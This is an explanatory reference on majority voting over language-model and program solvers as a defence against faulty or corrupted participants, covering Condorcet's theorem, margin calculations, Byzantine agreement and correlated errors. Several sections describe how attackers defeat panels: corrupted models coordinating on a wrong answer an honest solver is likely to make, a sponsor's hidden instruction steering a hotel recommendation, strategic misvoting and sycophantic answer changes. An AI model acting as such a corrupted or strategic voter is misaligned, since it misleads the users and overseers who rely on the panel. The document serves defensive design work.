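# Majority voting over several solvers as a defence against unreliable and adversarial participants

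## Majority voting over solvers, and the participants it must withstand

Majority voting over solvers means having several computer systems answer the same question separately and taking the most common answer as the result. Suppose five systems compute 17 × 24. Four return the correct answer, 408. The fifth has a fault, or somebody has tampered with it, and it returns 308. The result is 408, by four votes to one, whereas anyone who had asked only the fifth system would have got 308.

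The vote can also tolerate an error by one of the four good systems. If that system returns 418, 408 still wins with three votes, against one each for 418 and 308. If it returns 308 instead, 408 wins three to two. If a second good system also returns 308, the vote gives the wrong answer.

### Terms

A *solver* is anything that returns an answer to a question. It can be a language model (a program trained on text that writes its answer piece by piece), a single run of such a model, or a conventional program such as a logic solver or a search heuristic. A *panel* is the set of solvers whose answers are counted together. An *honest* solver tries to answer correctly but can make mistakes. A *corrupted* solver is one that an attacker steers towards a wrong answer. The *margin* is the winning answer's votes minus the runner-up's, which is three in the opening example.

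*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a paper on panels with corrupted members, notes that voting theorists call this procedure plurality voting, because the winner need not hold more than half the votes. This reference uses the common name, majority voting, and writes *strict majority* for more than half the votes, which means three in a panel of five. Three votes win whatever the other two solvers return, while two votes can win if the other three solvers all return different answers but lose if those three agree.

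All of this assumes a *verifiable task*, one whose final answer can be checked against a known solution or by a procedure. Multiplication qualifies, and so do the benchmarks in *The Consensus Trap*, which include mathematical word problems and puzzles about the order of objects. A panel can be called reliable only if a correct answer exists independently of the vote, which rules out tasks like choosing a holiday destination.

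### Where the votes come from

The simplest panel is one language model asked the same question many times. The model picks its words partly at random, so different runs follow different reasoning and sometimes reach different answers. Voting over these answers reduces the effect of a single unlucky run. It gives little protection against a defect in the model itself, or against an attacker who has altered the model or hidden an instruction in the question, because the same problem affects every run.

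A panel of different models spreads that risk. An attacker who controls one of five models from five companies controls only one vote. However, the models differ in skill, and a weak model's vote counts as much as a strong one's.

A panel can also include conventional programs. A calculator gives the same product every time, so running it twice adds nothing, and multiplication doesn't need a vote if a calculator is available. Programs are more useful on a panel when the problem is one they can also get wrong. A search heuristic may stop at a poor solution to a scheduling problem. A logic solver may be exact but still needs the puzzle translated correctly into its notation, and if a language model does the translation, its misreadings can make the solver's vote wrong.

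### From juries to language models

The mathematics comes from a 1785 essay by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, on the probability of decisions reached by vote. Swetz and Barnett's *Mathematical Treasures* describes the essay as a pioneering use of probability theory on social questions. Condorcet's theorem about juries was largely forgotten until Duncan Black rediscovered it in 1958.

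Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, brought voting over sampled answers to language models. At the time, researchers usually showed a model a few worked examples so that it wrote out its reasoning before answering, then took the single answer it reached by choosing the most likely word at each step. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 responses, ignored the reasoning, and took the most common final answer. They hypothesised that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when they differ, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers.

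On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent, averaged over ten repetitions. Most of the gain came from the first few samples, and Wang and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten because accuracy usually levels off quickly. They also found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy, so low agreement suggests that the answer may be wrong.

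They aimed to improve accuracy, and their main experiments had no attacker. The closest they came to a hostile condition was putting wrong numbers into the worked examples. This lowered the accuracy of another model, LaMDA-137B, from 17.1 to 14.9 per cent on GSM8K, and voting over 40 samples then raised it to 23.4 per cent. They also reported that panels of different models did much worse than repeated samples of one model. This is awkward for anyone who wants protection against a compromised model, because the panel that scored best in their tests has a single point of failure.

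### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem concerns a group that decides by simple majority. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, set out its assumptions in modern form:

- There are exactly two options, one of them correct, and beforehand each is equally likely to be the correct one.
- The voters choose independently of one another.
- Every voter is right with the same probability *p*.

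If *p* is above one half, the probability of a correct majority rises towards one with every pair of voters added, and if *p* is below one half, it falls towards zero. The theorem also assumes that all members want what is best for the group and differ only in their opinion of what that is (*Condorcet jury theorem*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics).

For an odd number *N* of voters, a majority is *m* = (*N* + 1)/2, and the probability that at least *m* of them are right is

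$$P_N = \sum_{h=m}^{N} \binom{N}{h}\, p^h (1-p)^{N-h}.$$

Take five voters, each right with probability 0.8. Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205, exactly four with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.410, and all five with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.328. The sum is 0.942 after rounding. A single voter errs once in five questions, and the panel about once in seventeen. The same formula gives the other values here:

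| Accuracy of each voter | 1 voter | 3 voters | 5 voters | 7 voters | 13 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.967 | 0.993 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.710 | 0.771 |
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.290 | 0.229 |

The bottom row matters even for a solver that is right on 80 per cent of all questions, because its chance of being right varies from question to question. It may be nearly perfect on the easy ones and usually wrong on the misleading ones, where a larger panel does worse. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats this as the main reason to doubt that large panels are nearly certain to be right. Even voters who never speak to each other share evidence and habits of thought, and when these mislead, they err together. For language models, *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof by Estornell and Liu that strongly correlated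 errors can lock in a wrong answer. Adding voters is still worthwhile in many cases, but the 0.942 figure assumes five independent solvers, so a real panel can't be assumed to reach it.

The restriction to two options is less of a worry, and relaxing it mostly helps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, List and Goodin showed in 2001 that with several options, voters need not be right more than half the time, as long as they are independent and alike and each is more likely to pick the correct answer than any particular wrong one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30 per cent of the time, where voting can still recover the correct answer if the wrong ones are diverse. This probably explains part of an odd result in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, where the small model UL2-20B rose from 4.1 to 7.3 per cent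 on GSM8K, though some questions must also have been much easier for it than others. The advantage disappears when the wrong answers cluster. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes how the vote amplifies the error when correct solutions are present but in a minority among the samples.

Both outcomes occur in practice. In *SafeLawBench* (2025), a safety benchmark, 18 of 20 models improved on average when a vote replaced a single answer, and all 18 had an average accuracy above 49 per cent. One weak model, a version of Vicuna-13B, lost 0.6 per cent. The 49 per cent figure is close to Condorcet's one half, but this is only suggestive, because an average over many questions hides the ones on which a model is usually wrong.

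### From accuracy to defence

Condorcet's voters make mistakes, but nobody is trying to mislead them. The case for voting as a defence rests on a simpler fact about counting, which *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states as a theorem. An odd number of models vote on an input that somebody may alter within certain limits. If a strict majority of the models return the same verdict on every permitted alteration, the vote also returns that verdict, whatever the remaining models do. The theorem makes no assumptions about probabilities or independence. The builder still has the hard task of finding such a majority, and the guarantee holds even if the majority's shared verdict is wrong.

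*The Consensus Trap* illustrates the limit of majority voting with a travel assistant that consults five language models. Three of them follow a sponsor's hidden instruction to recommend one hotel. The other two detect that the hotel has too few rooms, but they are outvoted. A panel's resistance therefore depends on both how many bad participants it has and how they vote.

### Four kinds of bad participant

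A *noisy* participant makes random errors that don't favour any particular wrong answer. Asked for 17 × 24, it returns 398 on one run and 418 on the next. Its errors are still independent of the other voters', but it violates the assumption of equal competence and, if it errs often enough, the requirement that *p* exceed one half. With only two options, a participant that knows nothing is equivalent to a coin toss. Replacing one of five voters at 0.8 with such a participant lowers the panel's accuracy from 0.942 to 0.896, the same as a panel of only three voters at 0.8. The damage is smaller on an open question, because a random wrong answer such as 398 rarely gets a second vote.

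A *confidently wrong* participant gives a wrong answer with high stated confidence, intentionally or not. For example, it adds 340 and 68, drops the carry, and returns 308 with complete certainty every time. In a plain count, 308 still gets only one vote. Confidence matters when solvers read one another's answers, or when the panel weights votes by stated confidence. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes such weighting schemes, including one that corrects for the general overconfidence of language models.

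The competence assumption fails here, because *p* is close to zero on such a question. One always-wrong voter alongside four at 0.8 lowers the panel's accuracy to 0.819, clearly worse than with a coin-tossing voter. Grofman and colleagues work out the case of two always-wrong voters alongside three at 0.8. All three good voters must then be right at once, which happens with probability 0.512. They also show that agreement can be misleading, since a unanimous verdict is never correct in a panel of two voters at 0.8 and one that is always wrong. An attacker can produce this behaviour deliberately. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) models the attacker as one compromised participant that commits to a plausible wrong answer and argues for it without hedging. Independence also fails if several participants hold the same false belief, for instance because they learned it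 from the same data.

A *strategic* participant chooses its answer for the effect on the result. For example, it works out 408, reckons that an honest solver or two may drop the carry, and votes 308 to help that mistake win the vote. A sponsor's agent in the hotel example has a motive to do this. Such a participant breaks the assumption about motive, which is that every voter wants the group to be right and votes accordingly. It also weakens independence, because its vote depends on what it expects the others to do. It is more dangerous than a participant with a fixed wrong answer because it can choose the wrong answer that others are already likely to give.

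Participants can vote strategically without bad intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a juror on a panel of nine who believes the defendant is guilty. Her vote matters only if the other eight split four to four, and in that case four competent colleagues believe the defendant is innocent, which makes innocence likelier than she had thought. So she votes to acquit, against her own judgement, because she wants the verdict to be correct. If every juror reasons this way, they acquit a defendant they all believe is guilty. The reasoning assumes that the others vote sincerely, so it fails if everyone follows it, and it is doubtful that many real voters do. Still, a builder who tells solvers to maximise the panel's accuracy, rather than just to answer the question, gives them a reason to vote this way.

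A *sycophantic* participant changes its answer to agree with a user or with other solvers. For example, it gets 408, the user says the answer is surely 308, and it returns 308. Votes changed this way are not independent. If four solvers copy a fifth that is right with probability 0.8, the vote is always unanimous, but the panel is right with probability 0.8, the same as the fifth solver alone. Keeping the solvers apart until they have voted prevents copying, but it does not help when the user's remark is part of the question, because every solver reads the same hint and several may separately give way to it.

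## Working out how many bad votes a panel can absorb

The harm a bad participant can do depends on how close the vote is without it. One dissenter changes nothing if the four other solvers agree on 408, but it decides the result if they split two to two. A builder can use this to calculate exactly how many bad votes a panel can absorb, either before the panel votes or once the votes are counted.

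### The margin rule

Let the winning answer have *a* votes and the runner-up *b*, so that the margin is *M* = *a* − *b*. An attacker who changes one vote does the most damage by moving it from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the margin by two. After *k* such changes the count stands at *a* − *k* to *b* + *k*, and the winner is still ahead if

$$a-k > b+k, \quad\text{that is,}\quad 2k < M.$$

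No other way of changing *k* votes does better. The winner can lose at most *k* votes, and every rival started with at most *b* votes and can gain at most *k*.

An attacker who adds *k* new votes can raise the runner-up's count to *b* + *k* but can't change the winner's count, so the result holds while *k* < *M*. The same limit applies to an attacker who only removes votes, for instance by crashing solvers. When *k* = *M*, the attacker can force a tie, which the tie-breaking rule then decides, so a cautious builder treats a tie as a loss.

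A four-to-one result has a margin of three. It survives one changed vote, which makes it three to two, but not two. It also survives two added votes against it, which make it four to three. If the five votes instead split three, one and one, the margin is only two, and one changed vote can produce a tie.

The rule can also be applied after a vote, starting from the margin. Suppose seven of nine solvers agree and the other two return the same wrong answer, a margin of five. A builder who believes that at most two of the nine are corrupted can conclude that the result would have been the same whatever the corrupted solvers had answered. The result could still be wrong, because the seven may have made the same mistake.

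### Five solvers and two possible answers

Nobody knows the margin before the vote, so the builder has to work with probabilities. If a question has two possible answers and honest solvers err independently, each with a 0.8 probability of being right, the terms of Condorcet's formula give the probability of each number of correct honest votes.

A panel of five needs three correct votes. With four honest solvers, the probability that all are right is 0.8⁴ = 0.4096. The probability that exactly three are right is also 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.4096. For exactly two, it is 6 × 0.8² × 0.2² = 0.1536. The table gives the sum for each panel.

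| Panel of five | Correct honest votes needed | Sum | Probability of a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five honest | 3, 4 or 5 | 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 | 0.942 |
| Four honest, one random | 3 or 4, or 2 plus a lucky random vote | 0.4096 + 0.4096 + ½ × 0.1536 | 0.896 |
| Four honest, one always wrong | 3 or 4 | 0.4096 + 0.4096 | 0.819 |
| Three honest, two always wrong | 3 | 0.8³ | 0.512 |
| Two honest, three always wrong | 3, which is impossible | none | 0 |

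The first always-wrong solver lowers the panel's accuracy by 12 percentage points, and the second lowers it by another 31. With two on the panel, the honest solvers still have a strict majority, but the vote is barely more accurate than picking one of the five at random, which would have an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

The familiar claim that a vote tolerates anything short of half therefore holds only for honest solvers that never err. In a large panel where a share *w* is always wrong, correct votes make up about (1 − *w*)*p* of the total, and this exceeds one half only if

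$$w < 1-\frac{1}{2p}.$$

The limit is about 17 per cent for *p* = 0.6, 37.5 per cent for *p* = 0.8, and about 47 per cent for *p* = 0.95.

Below the limit, a builder can recover the lost accuracy by adding honest solvers. Nine solvers with one attacker among them reach 0.944, about the same as five with none, and thirteen with two attackers reach 0.950. Offsetting each attacker takes roughly four extra solvers, provided the new ones err independently of the old.

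All of this assumes a known number of attackers, which a builder seldom has. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST*, propose a system in which programs, language models and people vote on whether each step of a model's written reasoning is sound. Their formula gives every seat on a panel of *k* a probability *ρ* of being malicious and every honest seat an error rate *ε*. With *q* correct votes needed, the panel succeeds with probability

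$$P=\sum_{m=0}^{k}\binom{k}{m}\rho^m(1-\rho)^{k-m}\sum_{c=q}^{k-m}\binom{k-m}{c}(1-\epsilon)^c\,\epsilon^{\,k-m-c}.$$

*m* is the number of malicious seats, which always vote wrongly, and *c* is the number of correct honest votes. The outer sum weights each case by the chance of having *m* malicious seats. For five solvers with *ε* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.1, the table's values of 0.942, 0.819 and 0.512 get weights of 0.590, 0.328 and 0.073, which gives 0.862.

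A seat votes correctly only if it is honest and makes no error, so the double sum can be replaced by Condorcet's formula for voters who are right with probability (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *ε*), here 0.72. Huang and colleagues claim that their system guarantees correctness with up to 30 per cent malicious participants. In their worked example, human auditors err 30 per cent of the time. If 30 per cent of the human seats were also malicious, each human vote would be correct with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and under a strict majority a larger human panel would do worse than a small one. The guarantee therefore has to depend on the other seats, which the example assumes are never malicious. It also assumes that programs never err and that language models err 5 per cent of the time.

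The formula also assumes that an attacker succeeds or fails with each solver independently. If all five solvers run on one company's servers and an attacker takes over those servers with probability 0.1, the panel is right with probability 0.9 × 0.942 = 0.848. Adding more solvers on the same servers cannot raise this probability above 0.9.

### Scattered and coordinated wrong votes

When a question has many possible answers, wrong votes can be split among them. Suppose nine solvers compute 17 × 24. Three honest solvers return the correct answer, 408. Three other honest solvers make different mistakes and return 398, 418 and 308. The remaining three are attackers.

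If the attackers each invent a different wrong answer, 408 wins with three votes, and every other answer gets one. If all three vote for 308, the honest solver that made that mistake gives them a fourth vote, and 308 wins four to three. If they agree on an invented answer such as 508, they only tie with 408 at three votes each. Coordination therefore helps the attackers most when they choose a mistake that an honest solver will also make. They could find a likely one by running a similar model on the question beforehand and noting its most common error.

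The margin rule explains the difference. The honest votes alone put 408 two votes ahead of the runner-up, and the attackers add three votes. 408 still wins if those votes are scattered, because no rival gains more than one, but it loses if all three go to the runner-up, because they exceed the margin.

The next table shows the same comparison for the panel of five, assuming that honest errors never coincide and that every tie counts as a failure. In the third column, two correct votes are enough to win.

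| Attackers among five | Two possible answers | Many answers, attackers scattered | Many answers, attackers join an honest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.942 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.819 | 0.973 | 0.819 |
| 2 | 0.512 | 0.896 | 0.512 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.640 | 0 |

Uncoordinated attackers are fairly harmless on open questions, and even with three of them the panel is right more often than not. If the attackers know which wrong answer to join, accuracy falls back to the two-answer figures. A builder who expects deliberate attack should therefore use the second column for planning, even for open questions. Accuracy falls further when honest errors coincide.

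With only two possible answers, a strategic solver does best to vote for the one it wants to win. With three or more, its best vote depends on the other votes. Suppose a solver prefers 508, would accept 308, and most wants to keep 408 from winning. If nobody else supports 508, it does better to vote for 308.

Switching to a different voting rule, such as one in which solvers rank several answers instead of naming one, would not remove this incentive. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers every rule that picks a single winner from the voters' rankings without using chance, and under which at least three answers can win. Under any such rule, either one voter always gets its favourite, or a voter can sometimes get a result it prefers by ranking the answers insincerely. The first case amounts to trusting a single solver, which defeats the purpose of a panel.

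The theorem shows that such situations exist, but not how often they arise or how easily a participant could recognise one. It also allows voters to have any preferences. If instead the answers are numbers and each participant wants the result as close as possible to its own preferred number, a panel that takes the median gives nobody a reason to misreport. This is useful for estimates but helps less with exact calculations such as 17 × 24, where 407 is as wrong as 308.

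### The majority barrier

Three attackers who agree defeat a plain count of five votes. One might hope that a cleverer way of counting would save the two honest solvers, but *The Consensus Trap* proves a limit on this for every rule that meets three conditions:

- The rule uses only the final answers and ignores the reasoning behind them.
- It treats all solvers alike, so only the number of votes for each answer matters.
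- It treats all answers alike, so renaming the answers renames the result in the same way.

The proposition is that no rule for choosing the panel's answer can resist both minority corruption and slight majority corruption, even if the rule uses chance, for instance to break a tie. The proof uses a panel of *N* solvers in which every honest solver returns the correct answer and every corrupted one returns the same wrong answer. A rule resists minority corruption if it chooses the correct answer with probability above one half whenever fewer than half of the solvers are corrupted. It resists slight majority corruption if it chooses the correct answer with probability at least one half when exactly *q* = ⌊*N*/2⌋ + 1 solvers, the smallest strict majority, are corrupted.

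To prove it, suppose that 408 is correct, that *q* solvers return 408, and that the other *N* − *q* return 308. The corrupted solvers are a minority, so a rule that resists minority corruption chooses 408 with probability above one half. Now swap the two labels, so that *q* solvers return 308 and *N* − *q* return 408. Because the rule treats answers alike, it now chooses 308 with probability above one half, and 408 with probability below one half. But 408 is still correct, so the *q* solvers that return 308 are a corrupted majority. Any such rule that resists minority corruption therefore fails against a corrupted majority, even a slight one.

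When a panel of five splits three to two, the answers alone don't show which group is honest. A rule that picks the less common answer would withstand three attackers but lose to one. Tossing a coin between the two answers would withstand one attacker but not three.

Every way around the barrier gives up at least one of the three conditions. A builder can give a trusted solver extra weight, which means no longer treating solvers alike, or check each answer, which means no longer treating answers alike, since 408 passes a check by division and 308 does not. Checking is an option on verifiable tasks whenever it takes less work than finding the answer. *The Consensus Trap* drops the first condition and has solvers extend one another's unfinished reasoning before voting.

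The proposition assumes that honest solvers are always right and that attackers all give the same wrong answer. If honest solvers sometimes make mistakes, the vote becomes unreliable at a smaller share of attackers, 37.5 per cent in the example above. A panel can tolerate a larger share when the attackers don't coordinate, as in the nine-solver panel where three correct votes beat six wrong ones spread across different answers.

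### Why some systems need 2*f* + 1 participants and others 3*f* + 1

Engineers of reliable computers worked on voting long before language models existed. They call a fault *Byzantine* if the faulty component may do anything at all, including return false outputs and coordinate with other faulty components. Schneider, in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990), considers identical copies of a program running on separate processors. A total of 2*f* + 1 copies can tolerate *f* Byzantine ones, because the *f* + 1 working copies all return the same output and outvote the rest. With only 2*f* copies, the vote could tie. If faulty copies can only stop, and never return a wrong output, *f* + 1 copies are enough, because at least one working copy remains.

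The figure of 2*f* + 1 depends on sound copies always agreeing. Schneider ensures this by using deterministic programs that receive the same requests in the same order. Language models are not guaranteed to agree, even when they are honest. When *f* + 1 of them return the same answer, at least one must be honest, but it may be wrong. Five solvers with two attackers therefore reach only 0.512 in the table, although 2*f* + 1 = 5.

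The number of bad votes a panel can absorb also depends on who counts them. Schneider points out that a fault in a single counter can spoil the output however many copies are sound. He lets the program that asked for the answer count the votes and accept an output once *f* + 1 different copies have returned it. If that program is itself faulty, a correct count would not have helped it.

A panel can also survive more than *f* faults over its lifetime if the operator removes faulty members before others fail. Removing the two always-wrong solvers from the panel of five leaves three honest ones and raises the probability of a correct result from 0.512 to 0.896. On verifiable tasks, the operator can look for such solvers by asking questions with known answers.

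The larger figure, 3*f* + 1, applies when there is no trusted counter and the participants must settle the result by sending messages to one another. A bad participant can then tell one participant that its vote is 408 and another that it is 308. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), describe a commander who sends an order to his lieutenants. The commander and some of the lieutenants may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

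If one of three generals is a traitor, no method can guarantee both that loyal lieutenants agree and that they obey a loyal commander. Suppose the first lieutenant receives "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant says he received "retreat". The second lieutenant may be lying, in which case the first must attack, because a loyal commander ordered it. Or the commander may be the traitor and have sent them different orders. The first lieutenant sees the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

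Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes the order he received to the other two, then takes the majority of the three values he has. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true copies of the order and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three values, so they reach the same decision. Lamport and colleagues extend the impossibility result to larger numbers by showing that if 3*f* or fewer generals could withstand *f* traitors, three generals could withstand one traitor by each playing the part of up to *f* generals.

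Unforgeable signatures remove the 3*f* + 1 requirement, because a commander who signs two different orders leaves proof of it. The signatures let participants agree on what each one said, but the honest side still needs enough votes to win a majority vote over those statements.

In most panels of solvers, one program sends out the question, collects the answers and counts them. Such a panel needs three members to withstand one attacker and five to withstand two, but the result depends entirely on that program. If the members instead keep their own tallies from unsigned messages, the panel needs four members against one attacker and seven against two. Even then, the members may agree on a wrong answer. Lamport and colleagues reason that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan could be called bad. This reasoning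 does not apply to honest solvers divided between 408 and 308, because at least one of those answers must be wrong.

### Guarantees against altered questions

An attacker may also alter the question that all the solvers read instead of corrupting the solvers themselves, which leaves no fixed group of corrupted solvers to count. The committee theorem in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* covers this case. If a strict majority of the models keep to one shared verdict under every alteration within a set distance, none of those alterations can change the result.

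A panel's result can change even if most of its models never change their verdicts, because those models may disagree with each other. Suppose three of five models always give the same verdict, but two of them answer A and the third answers B. If an alteration moves the other two models from A to B, the vote changes from 4–1 for A to 3–2 for B.

The probabilistic version starts from Condorcet's formula, which covers only accuracy on the question as asked. A model may answer the original correctly and fail on an altered copy. A guarantee against alterations requires that each model have a probability *s* above one half of returning the correct verdict on both the question and every permitted alteration of it, and that the models succeed or fail independently. The share of questions on which no permitted alteration can change the panel's verdict is then at least the value of Condorcet's formula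 with *s* in place of *p*.

Suppose five independent models are each right on 80 per cent of unaltered questions, but only on 60 per cent when an attacker may choose the worst permitted alteration. A majority vote is then right on 94.2 per cent of unaltered questions, but is guaranteed to withstand the attacker on only 68.3 per cent. Both figures assume independence, which *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* calls an idealisation.

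Both guarantees cover only alterations within the permitted distance, which the builder can set to include small changes such as a few altered characters. According to the thesis, prompt injection, where an attacker inserts instructions into the text a model reads, falls outside that range. Estimating *s* is also difficult, because trying every permitted alteration is rarely practical. A builder who tests only a sample will tend to set *s* too high, since an untested alteration may succeed.

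## Choosing solvers that do not make the same mistakes

Suppose nobody has tampered with a panel of five solvers, but three of them share a weakness that makes them drop a carry when computing 17 × 24. Those three return 308, the other two return the correct answer, 408, and the majority vote is wrong. Three coordinated attackers would produce the same split.

Shared mistakes also make an attack easier. If all five solvers would otherwise get the question right, an attacker has to corrupt three of them to change the result, but if two would already make the same mistake, such as dropping a carry, corrupting one of the others is enough.

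### Effective panel size

*Error correlation* (*r*) is the degree to which solvers fail on the same questions. It is zero if two solvers fail together only as often as they would by chance, and one if they fail on exactly the same questions. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) uses it to calculate how many independent solvers a correlated panel is equivalent to.

Count each correct vote as 1 and each wrong vote as 0. If *n* solvers are each right with probability *p* and err independently, the share of correct votes varies from question to question with variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. A larger panel therefore has a steadier share. If every pair of solvers has error correlation *r*, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. An independent panel with the same variance would have

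$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

members. Fifteen solvers at *r* = 0.3 give 15/5.2, or about 2.9. Five solvers at the same correlation already count as 2.3, and a thousand count as 3.3, because the value can never exceed 1/*r*. A builder with five such solvers who pays for another ten gets little for the money.

The formula describes how much the share of correct votes varies, which is related to how often the majority is right but doesn't determine it. To work that out, the builder needs to know how the errors are spread over the questions.

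### The shared-cause floor

Aksu models shared causes of error by letting every solver's chance of being right depend on the question. Once the question is fixed, the solvers err independently. With two possible answers, Condorcet's theorem applies to each question separately. As the panel grows, its error rate therefore tends to the share of questions on which each solver is more likely to be wrong than right. If there are no such questions, the vote still converges on the truth, but more slowly than with independent solvers.

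If solvers are right with probability 0.9 on 90 per cent of questions and 0.2 on the other 10 per cent, their average accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. The table applies Condorcet's formula to each group of questions and compares the result with the result for solvers that are right with probability 0.83 on every question.

| Panel size | Accuracy on the easy 90% | Accuracy on the hard 10% | Overall | Independent solvers at 0.83 |
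|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.104 | 0.885 | 0.923 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.058 | 0.898 | 0.963 |
| 9 | 0.999 | 0.020 | 0.901 | 0.990 |
| 15 | 1.000 | 0.004 | 0.900 | 0.999 |

The panel's accuracy peaks at 0.901 with nine solvers and then settles at 0.900. As the panel grows from five solvers to fifteen, its losses on the hard questions cancel about 70 per cent of its gains on the easy ones. The error correlation in this example is 0.31, so the formula gives even an infinitely large panel an effective size of only 3.2 independent solvers. But three independent solvers, each with an accuracy of 0.83, would reach 0.923, which this panel never does. The effective size is useful as a warning, but it can overstate a panel's accuracy.

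On the hard questions, twelve of the fifteen solvers are wrong on average, so the wrong answer typically wins by nine votes. The earlier remedy of adding about four honest solvers for each attacker fails here, because adding solvers with the same weakness cannot raise this panel's accuracy above 0.901, however many are added.

A cleverer way of combining the votes may not help either. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume that a hidden, normally distributed difficulty in each question affects all solvers alike. For equally accurate solvers facing true-or-false questions, they prove that even the best possible rule has an error rate of at least

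$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *ρ* is the correlation between the solvers' hidden scores, which is related to *r* but not equal to it. With *p* = 0.8 and *ρ* = 0.3, the floor is about 6 per cent. Aksu's model gives the same limit for a plain majority vote, so in a very large panel of this kind a different rule would gain nothing. Real solvers differ in accuracy and in how closely their errors match, which leaves more room for choosing members well.

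### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, measured how often current models fail together. They gave 15 models from at least 11 developers 305 four-option multiple-choice questions, without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905 and the weakest, Command R, 0.577. A majority vote over all 15 scored 0.843, although 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

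When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Questions that only one or two models miss may raise the average, because so few models have to agree, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was ten points more accurate than their average of 0.746, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is true only in comparison with the best models. Fifteen independent solvers, each with an accuracy of 0.746, would have reached about 0.98 by voting, even with only two options to choose from. The vote fell short of the best model partly because the models shared errors and partly because weak models had full votes. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone is the better choice for a builder who cares only about accuracy.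 A builder who fears that somebody has corrupted it could use the vote instead, which is about six points less accurate but does not depend on that model alone.

Flaws in the test caused some of the shared errors. Among the ten hardest questions, two referred to a document that the models had not received, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Two others had "both" or "none" as the correct answer, and all 15 models got them wrong. The models seem to share a habit of missing such answers, which could mislead a panel on any subject.

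Using models from different companies did not guarantee different answers. Manrique and colleagues grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, and the groups matched ability rather than developer. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which comes from its own developer. But this measure counts shared correct answers as well as shared mistakes, and two strong models will often agree because both are usually right. Finding out whether they make the same mistakes requires examining their errors separately from their correct answers.

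### Votes grouped by model family

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate among 17 models that answer questions about pictures. The models came from eight families, or lines of models with a common design and training, and five of them belonged to one family, Qwen2.5-VL. On VQAv2, a set of 20,001 questions, the average error correlation was 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. The gap was similar on two other benchmarks, at 0.14 on TextVQA and 0.15 on GQA.

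Choosing solvers from different families therefore helps, but most of the correlation remains. Bugaud estimates that the 17 models count as 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters, depending on the benchmark. This estimate uses a more generous calculation than the formula above, which gives fewer than two at the average correlation on VQAv2.

One remedy is to hold a vote within each family, then a vote among the families. Suppose five models from one family answer "red" and four models from four other families answer "blue". "Red" wins a plain count by five to four, but "blue" wins the vote among families by four to one. Bugaud's version also gives more weight to more accurate models and families. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for this version and the alternatives.

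| Method | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.29 | 82.88 | 64.25 |
| Plain majority vote, 17 models | 86.25 | 85.67 | 63.72 |
| Accuracy-weighted vote, 17 models | 86.70 | 85.87 | 64.02 |
| Family vote, 17 models | 86.57 | 85.27 | 64.18 |
| Accuracy-weighted vote, best model of each family | 86.63 | 85.13 | 64.02 |

Family voting did worse than the ordinary weighted vote on two of the three benchmarks. Bugaud emphasises its success on "misleading" questions, which the best model answers correctly and the weighted vote gets wrong. Family voting recovered 18 to 26 per cent of these, where the weighted vote scores zero by definition. But they make up only 1.5 to 6.5 per cent of all questions, and family voting spoiled correct results elsewhere. On VQAv2 it corrected 375 wrong answers but spoiled 404 right ones.

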